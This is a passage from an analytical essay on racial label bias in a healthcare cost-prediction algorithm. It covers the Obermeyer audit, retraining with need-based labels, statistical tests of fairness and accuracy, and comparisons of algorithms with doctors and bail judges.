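A perfect need score would also produce a different share of Black patients from 46.5%. Suppose there are three places, and a cost score gives them to white patients with 1, 2 and 6 illnesses. Below the cutoff are two Black patients, with 5 and 3 illnesses, and two white patients, with 7 and 4. The simulation replaces the white patients with 1 and 2 illnesses with the two Black patients and then stops, so Black patients hold two of the three places. A ranking by illness would instead choose the patients with 7, 6 and 5 illnesses, only one of whom is Black. The simulation leaves out the white patient with 7 illnesses because it only replaces white patients with Black ones.

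The swap also relies on illnesses recorded in the year the score was meant to predict, which no algorithm could have known in advance. When the researchers trained a score to predict illness, 26.7% of the people above the same cut-off were Black. The swap is therefore better evidence of how unequally the deployed score treated equally sick people than of whom the programme should have enrolled.

### Accurate about cost, and therefore wrong about need

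The score did well on the other test, which was how accurately it predicted cost for each group. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Black patients cost only slightly more than white patients with the same score, so an auditor who had checked only the cost predictions would have found almost nothing wrong.

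This is because Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, about a quarter of the average white patient's cost. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference was $1,144. This gap is hard to see in the overall averages because Black patients were sicker and so cost more overall ($8,442 a year, against $7,540 for white patients).

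A hypothetical example shows why predicting cost accurately leads to errors about need. Suppose half the patients are Black, and each illness costs $3,000 a year to treat in a white patient but $2,400 in a Black patient, because the Black patient gets less care for it. Two algorithms predict cost without using race. One uses only the number of illnesses each patient has, so it predicts the average, $2,700 per illness. The other also uses last year's bills.

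| Patient | Actual cost | Prediction from illnesses alone | Prediction from illnesses and past bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, 5 illnesses | $15,000 | $13,500 | $15,000 |
| Black, 5 illnesses | $12,000 | $13,500 | $12,000 |
| White, 4 illnesses | $12,000 | $10,800 | $12,000 |

The first algorithm ranks the two patients with five illnesses equally, and above the patient with four. But it predicts cost inaccurately and fails the calibration test, because among patients predicted to cost $13,500, white patients cost $3,000 more than Black patients. The second algorithm predicts every cost perfectly and passes the test, but the extra accuracy introduces bias, because it ranks a Black patient with five illnesses level with a white patient with four.

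Leaving out race does not prevent this, because past bills reflect how much care each patient gets for each illness. The audited algorithm's inputs included detailed costs and procedures, so it could learn those differences in care without data on race.

Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, state the problem formally, with this algorithm as their main example. Let C be cost, N need, X the algorithm's inputs and A the patient's group. Cost is a biased proxy for need if:

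E[N | E[C | X, A], A = Black] ≠ E[N | E[C | X, A], A = white]

The inner term, E[C | X, A], is the best possible prediction of cost from the patient's group and the other inputs. The formula therefore describes the gap in need that remains between patients with the same score even when nobody could predict cost any better. This means some standard repairs can backfire. If a developer notices that cost predictions are less accurate for one group and fits a separate model for each group, the new models may be fairer about cost but less fair about need. Failing a test on cost doesn't show that a score is fair about need either.

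Obermeyer and colleagues discuss two broad explanations for why Black patients cost less, both drawn from other research rather than measured in the audit. One is poverty, which can keep even insured people from getting care if they lack transport or can't leave a job or a child. The other is race itself, through discrimination or a lack of trust between patients and doctors. They cite an experiment that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or white doctor and found that patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black. The spending pattern seems to fit both explanations, since Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

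The manufacturer's choice of cost as the label was not unusual or obviously careless. The programme was partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. A buyer who compared products on that measure would have had no reason to notice the problem.

### The manufacturer's replication and other evidence

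The first results came from one hospital, which could have been unusual. After Obermeyer and colleagues sent their results to the algorithm's manufacturer, the company ran the same tests on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients with the same scores. This confirmation is more credible because the company had reason to hope for a different result.

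The replication is less informative about the size of the problem. The figure is a total, and the paper does not report how many of the patients were Black. If 10% were, the total would come to about 0.13 extra illnesses per Black patient, far less than the gap of one illness at the 97th percentile in the hospital. But an average across a national sample should be smaller, because most of the patients have low scores and few illnesses. The replication also left out Medicare patients, who tend to be older and sicker.

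*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found a similar pattern in a national survey that follows people's health and medical spending for two years. In the group with the highest spending, Black people had slightly higher spending than white people but were considerably sicker, as measured by emergency visits, nights in hospital, chronic conditions and their own ratings of their health. The groups were based on actual spending rather than any company's score, which suggests the problem would affect cost scores in general.

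Using the synthetic data, Modenesi and colleagues converted each score into a predicted number of illnesses. The predicted number fell short by 0.65 illnesses more for Black patients than for white patients. The researchers then grouped patients with similar medical histories. In one group, of people with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, the score predicted too few illnesses for both races. This group contained 49% of the Black patient-years but only 33% of the white ones, and within it the shortfall was still 0.61 illnesses larger for Black patients.

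The score seems to have underrated Black patients compared with similar white patients. It also seems to have underrated very sick people in general, who were disproportionately Black. For the 3% of patient-years with the most earlier conditions and kidney disease, the score implied an average of 4.3 illnesses, but the patients actually had 7.7. Many of these patients were white, and the swap simulation would not have given any of those white patients a place.

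The cost gap is also less certain among the sickest patients. In Middlebury's *Replication Study* (2024), a university course exercise using the same synthetic data, the difference in spending between Black and white patients is fairly stable up to five chronic conditions. Beyond that it swings widely in both directions, probably because so few patients have that many conditions. The $1,801 average therefore isn't a reliable estimate of the gap for someone with eight or nine conditions.

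### A failure of measurement

The case can also be understood as a failure of measurement, without starting from race or algorithms. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach take this view in *Measurement and Fairness*. Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe, such as social status or intelligence, and have developed ways to check whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to. Jacobs and Wallach argue that developers of algorithms often skip these checks and treat the measurement as if it were the thing itself.

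Some measurement errors average out. If you measure someone's height repeatedly with a ruler, some measurements will be slightly too high and others slightly too low, but the average will be about right. If you take heights from dating websites, more data won't help, because people exaggerate, and men do so more often and by more than women. Label bias is like this second kind of error, so collecting millions of insurance claims does not remove it.

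Several of the checks that Jacobs and Wallach describe apply to the cost score:

- **Does it look plausible?** Yes, because sicker people generally do cost more. This is the weakest check.
- **Does it capture only what it should?** No. Costs depend on access to care as well as health.
- **Does it agree with other measures of the same thing?** This helps only if the other measures are sound. One cost score will probably agree with another, which proves little.
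- **Does it predict related facts that nobody used to build it?** This is where the audit caught the problem, since patients with the same predicted cost differed in health.
- **What happens when people use it?** The answer depends on what the programme does for patients and how the hospital would otherwise choose them.

The fourth check goes beyond the usual test on fresh data, which a cost score can easily pass.

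Jacobs and Wallach explain the cause of the problem persuasively, but they go too far in two places. They treat it as a warning sign in itself that only 18% of the patients identified for the programme were Black, although only 12% of the sample was Black. The 18% looks low only once we know how ill the patients were. They also conclude that such models make racial disparities in health worse, which is an answer to the last check, but the audit did not collect the evidence for it.

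### Illnesses that nobody recorded

The audit's measure of need is also a proxy. It counts an illness only if someone has diagnosed and recorded it, and people who have trouble getting care may also have trouble getting a diagnosis. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) gives the example of diabetes, which many people have without a diagnosis. A model trained on diagnoses will therefore underestimate their risk.

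Black patients were also less likely than white patients to get tests that doctors use to diagnose severe disease, such as sepsis, according to University of Michigan research reported in *Accounting for bias in medical data* (Smith, 2024). Some sick Black patients therefore probably look healthy in the data.

If the same thing happened at the hospital in the audit, the true gap in need was larger than the measured one. The measured gap could also be too large, because Black patients went to the emergency department almost twice as often, and each visit is a chance to record another diagnosis. But they also had fewer outpatient visits, where doctors diagnose many chronic illnesses. The blood pressure and laboratory results make it unlikely that record-keeping created the whole gap, although these results also exist only for patients who had the tests. On balance, the gap was probably in the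 direction the audit reported and may have been larger.

Everyone in the sample had insurance and a primary care doctor, so the results don't directly cover people without either, for whom past costs are presumably an even worse guide to illness. The main comparison was only between Black and white patients, so it could not detect, for example, a problem specific to Black women.

### Passed over, but at what cost?

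The audit is strong evidence that the score passed over Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it selected. In the welfare formula, this finding informs need and D (whom the algorithm selects). The formula also requires t, the benefit of the help, and D under the benchmark. The audit measured neither, and it did not examine the burden of evaluation.

Without knowing how much the programme helped patients, we can't say what the passed-over patients lost. Each swap in the simulation raises total welfare only if the sicker patient would benefit more than the healthier one, which both the audit and the hospital assumed. If the programme did little for anyone, being passed over was unfair but did patients little harm.

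Studies in this field often lack a benchmark. In *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, a review for a US government agency, Tipton, Leas and Flores (2023) found 17 studies of how algorithms affect racial and ethnic differences in care or health. Only three compared an algorithm with no algorithm or with the previous system. The 2019 audit was the only one of the 17 to study care management programmes. Tipton and colleagues rated its risk of bias as moderate and concluded only that the score "could result" in unequal access.

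Another study in the review shows what a benchmark adds. It compared patients waiting for a lung transplant before and after the introduction of a score to set priorities. Before the score, 43.8% of Black patients and 30.8% of white patients died or became too sick for a transplant within three years of joining the list. Afterwards, the figures were 14.0% and 13.3%. Other improvements in care may explain part of the change, but the comparison does show that both groups did better after the score was introduced, which even a thorough audit of the score alone could not have found.

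For care management, the obvious benchmark is doctors choosing patients without a score, though they might not have avoided the problem either. Some of the likely reasons for the gap in spending, such as discrimination and poor communication, also affect doctors' decisions, and a doctor can't easily refer a patient who rarely manages to get an appointment. Obermeyer similarly told Scientific American that "humans are biased, too". Comparing the cost score with other software is much easier, because researchers can run a new algorithm on the same past records and see whom it would have chosen.

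## Retraining on past data: would a different label or fewer inputs have chosen better?

Obermeyer and colleagues made this kind of comparison by training new algorithms on the hospital's records. Such a comparison can show who would have been offered a place under each score, but not how having a place would have affected them, because all the care in the records had already happened.

### Three labels

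The team built three models that differed only in their label. The first predicted a patient's total cost in the following year. The second predicted avoidable cost, defined as the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up that year. None of the models used race as an input. The team trained them on a random two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest.

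The table shows how many of the patients at or above the 97th percentile were Black, and what share of each outcome those patients later accounted for.

| Label | Total cost | Avoidable cost | Active chronic illnesses | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

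The differences in the models' performance are not small in relative terms, although Obermeyer and colleagues described the performance as "notably similar" and emphasised how much more the Black share varied. Switching the label from total cost to illness raises the top group's share of all illnesses by about 41% in relative terms. The sample average was about 1.3 illnesses, so the average patient in the top group would have had roughly 6.3 illnesses instead of 4.5.

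The top group's share of total cost falls by about 27% under the need score. That doesn't necessarily undermine saving money, which is one of the programme's aims. Care management programmes tend to raise spending on primary care and help at home, and any savings come from preventing the crises that put people in hospital. The top group's share of avoidable cost is almost the same under the need score (18.2%) as under the cost score (18.7%), and the difference could easily be chance. A hospital that wanted to prevent expensive admissions would therefore have had little reason to prefer the cost score to the need score, and a good reason to predict avoidable cost directly.

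The table doesn't show which label is best, because each model comes first in the column for its own label. The best label depends on what a nurse can change. If patients benefit mainly by avoiding emergencies, avoidable cost may track benefit better than a count of illnesses does. But the label overstates what is avoidable, because it includes every emergency visit and hospital stay, whether or not better care could have prevented it.

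The top group chosen by the team's cost model also had a smaller share of Black patients than the one chosen by the deployed score (14.1% against 17.7%). The team trained its model on this hospital's patients, while the manufacturer used national data, so the team's model probably predicted these patients' costs better. The comparison is rough because the two percentages come from different parts of the data, but it fits the idea that predicting cost more accurately can make a score less fair as a measure of need.

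### A combined label on national data

After the manufacturer replicated the audit on its 3.7 million patients, it and the researchers began looking for a fix. They kept the same patients, inputs and training process, but changed the label from future cost to an index that combined predictions of health and cost. With the new label, the number of excess illnesses among Black patients at equal scores fell 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

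Retraining on the new label left about a sixth of the racial gap, and that label still included cost. The summary that *Science* published with the paper is therefore too strong in stating that dropping cost as a proxy for need "eliminates the racial bias" in predicting who needs extra care.

The 84% measures how much closer equal scores came to meaning equal illness across the whole ranking, not the effect on patients. Most people in the ranking are far from getting a place in a programme, so the number of places that would have gone to different people could be larger or smaller than the figure suggests.

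Still, a simple change produced a large improvement. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that label biases are fixable, without any special statistical technique for removing the influence of race. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) more cautiously describes label bias as fixable "at least in some circumstances". That caution seems right, since many organisations have no record of the outcome they care about, whereas this hospital had diagnoses it could use in place of bills.

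### When fewer inputs do better

Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but police records contain arrests, and many crimes never lead to one. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that a developer who has only such a proxy can sometimes improve a score by using fewer inputs.

Let Y be the outcome that matters and Y′ the label. Let X be the inputs that the developer will use in any case, and Z the inputs that the developer might add. Write Ŷ(X) for the best prediction of the label from X alone, and Ŷ(X,Z) for the best prediction from both. Adding Z changes the average squared error, measured against the outcome that matters, by:

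E[(Ŷ(X,Z) − Y)²] − E[(Ŷ(X) − Y)²] = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2 × E[Cov(Ŷ(X,Z), Y | X)]

If the result is positive, the extra inputs make the score worse. The two variance terms together give the improvement in predicting the label, which is never negative. Oddly, this improvement counts against adding Z, because new inputs spread people's predictions apart, which adds error unless the predictions move in the right direction.

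Among people who look alike on X, the covariance term is positive if those with higher predictions also tend to have higher true outcomes. The extra inputs help only if this covariance is more than half the improvement in predicting the label. When the label is the true outcome, the covariance equals the whole improvement, so extra inputs can't hurt, but that is no longer guaranteed when the label is systematically biased.

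Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a simpler rule for a single extra input whose effect on the prediction is linear. The model should omit it if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, the extra input is correlated with the label but is either uncorrelated with the true outcome or correlated with it in the opposite direction.

In their example, two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer crimes but is more likely to be arrested again. Including neighbourhood as an input therefore improves predictions of arrest but worsens predictions of crime.

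Something similar can happen with medical bills. Suppose two patients have the same diagnoses on record:

- One sees doctors easily, has 4 illnesses and will cost as much next year as a typical patient with 5.
- The other rarely gets to a clinic, has 5 illnesses and will cost as much as a typical patient with 4.

A model that uses only the diagnoses predicts 4.5 for both patients. It is wrong about illness by 0.5 each time, so its average squared error is 0.25. A model that also uses last year's bills predicts 5 for the first patient and 4 for the second. These predictions match cost exactly but are wrong about illness by 1 each time, so the average squared error for illness rises by 0.75, to 1. The formula gives the same increase: 0.25 − 0 − 2 × (−0.25) = 0.75.

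Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on the synthetic data the audit team released. They trained two models to predict next year's medical costs. One had 150 inputs, covering current health, past spending and demographics, and the other had 128, all about current health. They then counted the high-need patients each model would have enrolled, defining high need as at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size they considered, and also enrolled more Black patients.

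This is a striking result for two models with the same flawed label, but it doesn't isolate the effect of past spending. The smaller model also left out age, sex and race, and any of these could account for some of the difference. The larger model also differs from the deployed algorithm, which never used race. A health system that removed past spending from its own cost score might gain less.

The theorem is also about average squared error across everyone, whereas a care management programme depends on who scores in the top few per cent. The health case suggests that the pattern also holds for choosing patients, but one example doesn't prove it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues present the health case as an estimate of "welfare costs", but they count high-need patients and don't measure how much those patients would benefit.

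Developers usually find it hard to tell in advance whether an input will do harm, because they can calculate how it relates to the label but not how it relates to an outcome that nobody has recorded. The researchers illustrate this by simulating future crime under various assumptions for 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved the score if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than otherwise similar people, but including it was better if they were sufficiently more likely to offend. The researchers could not tell from the arrest data which assumption was true.

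They suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group, even one too small to train a model on, and using it to decide which inputs to keep. A hospital could do this by giving a sample of its patients a thorough set of tests.

### Testing for a score that is both fairer and more accurate

A hospital accused of discrimination might reply that it can't close the gap between Black and white patients without choosing people who are less ill. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2025) develops a statistical test of this defence and applies it to the cost score. Its data cover 48,784 patients, slightly fewer than the audit's 49,618, so they probably come from the synthetic release.

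They measured accuracy separately for each race, as the average number of active illnesses among the patients whom the score selected. Unfairness was the difference between the two averages. The test works as follows:

1. Train a new score to predict illness, using a random half of the data.
2. In the other half, select about 3% of patients with the new score and about 3% with the old one.
3. Check whether the new score selects sicker patients of both races and narrows the gap between them, by more than chance would explain.
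4. Repeat with other random halves and use the median result, so that a researcher can't report only the luckiest split.

Across seven splits of the data, the average number of illnesses rose from about 6.5 to 7.6 among selected Black patients and from about 5.1 to 7.4 among selected white patients, so the gap shrank from about 1.4 illnesses to 0.25. After allowing for chance, Auerbach and colleagues showed that a new score could cut the gap by up to 64% with no loss of accuracy for either race, or improve accuracy by up to 9% for both races without widening the gap.

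The change was larger among white patients, which fits Modenesi and colleagues' finding that the score underrated very sick people in general. A score based on need would therefore also replace some white patients with sicker white patients.

However, this measure of accuracy doesn't account for how many places each group gets. A score that gave Black patients ten places, all for people with nine illnesses, would count as more accurate for them than one that gave them a hundred places for people with seven illnesses. The test therefore shows that a new score could choose sicker people from each group, but not that each group would be better off overall.

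The improvement also disappeared when Auerbach and colleagues defined accuracy as the cost of the selected patients. This is unsurprising, since the old score was designed to find expensive patients.

The choice of definition could matter in law. In a typical American case about a policy that disproportionately disadvantages one racial group, the organisation can argue that the policy serves a legitimate purpose. The policy is still unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve that purpose as well. Under this test, the cost score is hard to defend if the hospital's purpose is to find ill patients, and easier to defend if it is to find expensive ones. But a hospital that said it wanted to prevent costly admissions would have to explain why it predicted cost rather than those admissions.

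### Finding a bad label in a small sample

It would take less work to notice a bad label before building a score. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this called AEquity. It trains an autoencoder, a model that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it, on samples of different sizes to estimate how many examples it takes to learn the patterns in a group's data.

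To compare labels, they make this estimate separately for the Black and white patients whom each label marks as high-risk. The two estimates should be close if the label picks out similar kinds of patients in both groups, so if they are far apart, the label may mean different things for different groups.

Gulamali and colleagues tried this on 1,024 patients from the audit's released data, with equal numbers of Black and white patients. When total cost was the label, they estimated that one group of high-risk patients needed about 39% more examples than the other, a difference of 0.47 on a scale where each point is a doubling. The method also flagged avoidable cost. When the label was the number of active chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically significant.

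The method could be a useful early warning, especially because models trained on each of the three labels had similar predictive power. But it can only compare labels someone has already thought of and collected. It also measures how hard a group's data are to learn, not whether the label is wrong.

In a national health survey, Gulamali and colleagues also found a gap of 1.00 between Black and white people when the label was death within a year, and 0.60 when it was death within five years. They take this as evidence that the five-year label is less biased. But deaths are recorded whether or not the person could get to a doctor, so the gap may reflect real differences in how people die. They acknowledge that their method can't identify the underlying cause of a bias.

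So a warning from AEquity justifies investigating a label but is not enough to reject it. Avoidable cost may still be a sensible label for a programme meant mainly to prevent emergencies.

### Records as both teacher and examiner

All these re-analyses support basing the label more on illness and less on cost, but only the manufacturer's test of the combined label used a separate set of patients. The others seem to share synthetic data that imitate a single hospital's records, so they do not confirm one another independently. Even a good imitation may be unreliable for patients with rare combinations of illnesses, who are especially common at the top of the ranking.

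A need score, like the audit, also misses illnesses that nobody recorded. Suppose doctors diagnose 90% of white patients' illnesses but only 75% of Black patients' illnesses. A white patient with 5 illnesses and a Black patient with 6 would each have, on average, 4.5 on record. A need score trained on those records would rank the two patients equally, and an audit based on the same records would not reveal the error.

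Coots and colleagues show how a better label can reduce this problem. In an example about diabetes, they combined survey answers about past diagnoses with results from a blood test given as part of the survey, so the label could include people with undiagnosed diabetes. Hospitals rarely have these blood test results for everyone.

The same example shows that a much better prediction need not bring a much better outcome. Coots and colleagues trained two diabetes models on about 18,000 people, one with race as an input and one without. The model without race underestimated the risk for Asian people and overestimated it for white people. Yet both models would have given 94% of people the same advice about screening. Under a simple formula for the costs and benefits of screening, adding race increased the total benefit by only 0.2%. Most of the people whose advice changed were close to the cut-off,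 where the costs and benefits of screening are nearly equal.

Changing the label of a cost score would probably matter more than this. It raises the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 26.7%, so at least an eighth of the places must go to different people. Because places are scarce, some patients just below the cut-off may have a lot to gain, but retraining on old records can't measure how much.

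### How few studies follow patients

The wider research on correcting medical algorithms has the same weakness. Tipton and colleagues also reviewed 44 studies, published between 2011 and 2023, of ways to reduce racial and ethnic bias in health care algorithms. Twenty-six compared models or simulated their effects, and 17 used data on groups of patients, either at one time or over a period. Only one was a randomised trial, and it tested an algorithm for dosing warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots.

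Even these numbers overstate the evidence about patients. The 17 studies include the 2019 audit, which followed real patients only under the old score, so no patient in it received care because of a new label.

Most of the studies also examined a different kind of correction. In 24 of the 44, researchers removed race from an algorithm, usually a formula for estimating kidney function. Removing race could not have fixed the cost score, which never included it. Only two studies, including the audit, examined algorithms that predict health care costs and use. The important change was to the label, although Tipton and colleagues describe the audit as replacing an input.

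### Whether the correction reached patients

In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues said they were working with the manufacturer, without pay, to develop a better predictor of health. They hoped to include it in a future version of the product and hoped other companies would follow. We can't tell from this plan which score hospitals later used. A company can release a better version while its customers keep the old one, and a hospital that installs the new version may still leave most enrolment decisions to doctors.

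Later evidence on this is thin. Five years after the audit, Coots and colleagues still described predicting future medical expenses as a common way to choose patients, but the study they cite for this is the audit itself, which is weak evidence of what hospitals were doing by then. In June 2026, Obermeyer appeared on *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a podcast episode from the health-policy organisation KFF, to discuss the industry's progress. The title suggests that the question was still open. To answer it convincingly, researchers would need to compare the patients a health system enrolled before and after changing its label, and then follow their health.

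The federal government has tried to make health systems check their algorithms. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Gulamali and colleagues quote a proposed rule that would apply the prohibition to discrimination "through the use of clinical algorithms in decision-making". The Department of Health and Human Services' final rule, issued in 2024, covers "patient care decision support tools" more broadly. It requires organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate.

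This duty depends on a tool's inputs, but the problem with the cost score was its label. The audited algorithm would have come under the duty only because it used age and sex. A cost score that used only diagnoses and past bills could have the same label bias without triggering the duty, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply. A hospital could also comply by documenting its tools and reviewing their inputs, and still choose patients by predicted cost. It is unclear how strictly the government was enforcing the rule in late 2026.

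## Comparing algorithms with doctors and judges on past cases

A cost score can be badly biased and still choose patients better than the people it replaces. Obermeyer and colleagues had some evidence on this because they knew which patients had joined the programme and could simulate who would have joined under other rules. In the simulations, they kept the number of places at 1.3% of patient-years, or about 1,300. The last column below is calculated from the sample average of about 1.3 illnesses.

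| How the places are filled | Black share | Share of all costs | Share of all illnesses | Illnesses per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% | 3.3 |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% | 3.4 |
| By predicted illness among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% | 6.3 |
| Highest cost scores | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 4.6 |
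| Highest need scores | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% | 7.5 |

For the second row, the team calculated the share of patients who had joined at each percentile of the deployed score, then drew that share at random from the same percentile. This simulates doctors who respond to the score but ignore everything else about the patient. The last two rows use the team's own models.

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the algorithm's bias, but even this may overstate the doctors' effect. The Black share was 19.2% with the doctors' choices and 18.3% without them, a difference of about a dozen patient-years that was not statistically significant in the team's own test (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%, so the doctors achieved at most about a tenth of the possible increase.

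The doctors' choices look worse when measured by illness. The patients who enrolled were no sicker than a random draw from people with similar scores, and they had fewer illnesses than the patients the biased cost score would have picked. The need score would have picked patients with many more illnesses than either group.

However, enrolment also depended on administrative rules and on whether patients accepted. Some doctors may have passed over very sick patients because a nurse could do little for them, which would look like a mistake if their choices were judged by counting illnesses. The doctors were also choosing from patients the deployed score had flagged, so their choices don't show whom they would have picked without it.

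### Two mistakes in testing for heart attacks

Doctors' decisions are easier to check when a medical test follows. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) discusses a 2022 study of emergency departments by Mullainathan and Obermeyer. When someone arrives with chest pain, a doctor must decide whether to order a stress test, which checks how the heart responds to exertion. Some patients also have a catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart. Testing a patient who only has acid reflux wastes money and the patient's time, but sending home someone who is having a heart attack can be fatal.

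Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained an algorithm to predict the risk of heart attack from information such as heart tracings, medical history and symptoms. They then compared its predictions with doctors' decisions and with what happened to the patients. They found two kinds of error:

- **Wrong ranking.** Doctors tested some patients whose risk was predictably low, and failed to test others whose risk was predictably high. Some of the untested high-risk patients went on to have serious heart problems or die.
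- **Wrong threshold.** Doctors also set the bar for testing too low, so they ordered tests whose expected health gain was too small to justify the cost.

Ludwig and colleagues calculate that correcting both errors would reduce testing by 34.7% with no loss of social welfare. Among Medicare patients, this would mean 17,640 fewer stress tests a month, out of 50,838, and 11,908 fewer catheterisations, out of 34,318.

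The 34.7% combines two corrections that affect patients differently. Better ranking moves tests towards people who gain more from them, so it should help patients as a group. A higher threshold mainly saves money. Ludwig and colleagues value a year of life at $150,000, as medical cost-effectiveness studies often do. At that price, a $4,000 stress test has to add about ten days of life on average. A test that adds five days is poor value for Medicare, but a patient whose bill Medicare pays loses those five days without it. The patient also avoids the time and discomfort of the test, though, and perhaps an invasive procedure afterwards.

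### Whom judges send to jail before trial

Judges also make decisions that depend on a prediction. In the United States, a defendant goes before a judge within 48 hours of arrest, and the judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York State law requires judges to consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court hearing.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on New York City cases and compared its ranking with the judges' decisions. A very large share of defendants posed almost no risk, but judges jailed about 10% of them. Judges also released nearly half of a group of defendants whose predicted failure rate was as high as four in five.

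In a simulation where the algorithm made the decisions, up to 41.9% fewer defendants went to jail with no increase in crime. Alternatively, the city could have jailed as many people as before and reduced crime by up to 24.7%. Ludwig and colleagues put the reduction in jailing at up to 40%, with no increase in crime or missed hearings.

The first option would let thousands of defendants go home. The second would free some low-risk defendants and jail the same number of high-risk ones in their place, so the public would gain but defendants as a group might not. A more accurate algorithm makes either option possible, and a government has to choose between them.

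New York City had used a simpler algorithm to advise its judges since 2003, so the judges in this comparison made their decisions with that algorithm's advice rather than alone.

### Outcomes nobody sees

The bail study was subject to a problem called selective labels, which arises when outcomes are known only for people whom the earlier decision-maker chose to test, release or treat. An algorithm that jails fewer people would release some whom the judges jailed, and there is no record of what those people would have done if released.

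A simulation can make the algorithm look too good if the researcher assumes that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same criminal record and charge. A judge may have noticed something in court that nobody wrote down, such as a threat, or a relative willing to make sure the defendant turned up. If judges used such information well, the defendants they jailed were riskier than the ones they released with the same record and charge.

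Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of the problem by using differences between judges. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80:

1. Start with the 90 people the lenient judge released, whose later behaviour is on record.
2. Remove the 10 whom the algorithm ranks as riskiest, as if the court had jailed them.
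3. Compare the remaining 80 with the 80 people the strict judge released.

If 4 of the first 80 commit a crime or miss a hearing, compared with 7 of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm did better than the strict judge at choosing which extra 10 people to jail. This comparison uses only observed outcomes, but it can only test an algorithm that is stricter than a real judge. The estimate of 41.9% fewer people in jail is less certain, because it also relies on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved.

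Without such assumptions, a researcher can usually only put limits on the answer. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains a method from Ben-Michael and colleagues for calculating the limits. When there is one human decision-maker and no extra information about each case, the width of the range is:

(1 + ℓ) × the share of people whom the human refused and the algorithm would accept

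Here ℓ is the cost of wrongly refusing someone, relative to the cost of wrongly accepting someone.

Suppose judges jailed 300 of 1,000 defendants, and the algorithm would release 120 of those 300. Releasing them would add 120 errors if all of them would have committed a crime or missed a hearing, and remove 120 errors if none would have. If wrongly jailing someone is as bad as wrongly releasing someone (ℓ = 1), the range is 240 errors per 1,000 defendants, or 0.24. If wrongly jailing someone is three times as bad, the range doubles to 0.48. Giving more weight to wrongly jailed defendants therefore makes it harder to determine from past records whether the algorithm is an improvement.

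D'Amour ran into the same problem as a student, while advising a company that made small loans. The company's records showed the loss when a borrower defaulted, but showed nothing when a loan officer turned down someone who would have repaid. Past data therefore tend to measure an institution's losses better than those of the people it refuses.

Newer statistical methods still need assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates only if two conditions hold. Among people with the same recorded information, those whose outcomes are missing must resemble those whose outcomes are known, and everyone must have had some chance of a decision that revealed their outcome. The first condition fails if judges make good use of what they see in court.

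Money also affects which outcomes researchers can see. As Liu and colleagues point out, a judge sets a bail amount, and the defendant then pays it or doesn't. Two people may get the same bail, but only the one who can find a few hundred dollars is released and has a chance to show up for trial. The records therefore contain less evidence about poor defendants who would have been safe to release.

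The heart-attack study had a similar gap, because untested patients had no test results. Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked instead at these patients' later health. They also compared shifts whose staff ordered more tests with shifts whose staff ordered fewer, since patients rarely choose who is on duty when they arrive. This let them check whether doctors had good reasons for not testing patients the algorithm rated high-risk, and the results supported the finding that doctors were missing people they should have tested.

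Selective labels matter less for care management, because a hospital records patients' diagnoses, however incompletely, whether or not they join the programme.

### What else the decision-maker might care about

A comparison can be unfair to the doctor or judge even when every outcome is on record, because they may care about things the algorithm does not predict. Economists call these omitted payoffs. A judge who seems bad at predicting missed hearings may be trying to prevent violent crime, or to avoid jailing a disproportionate number of Black defendants.

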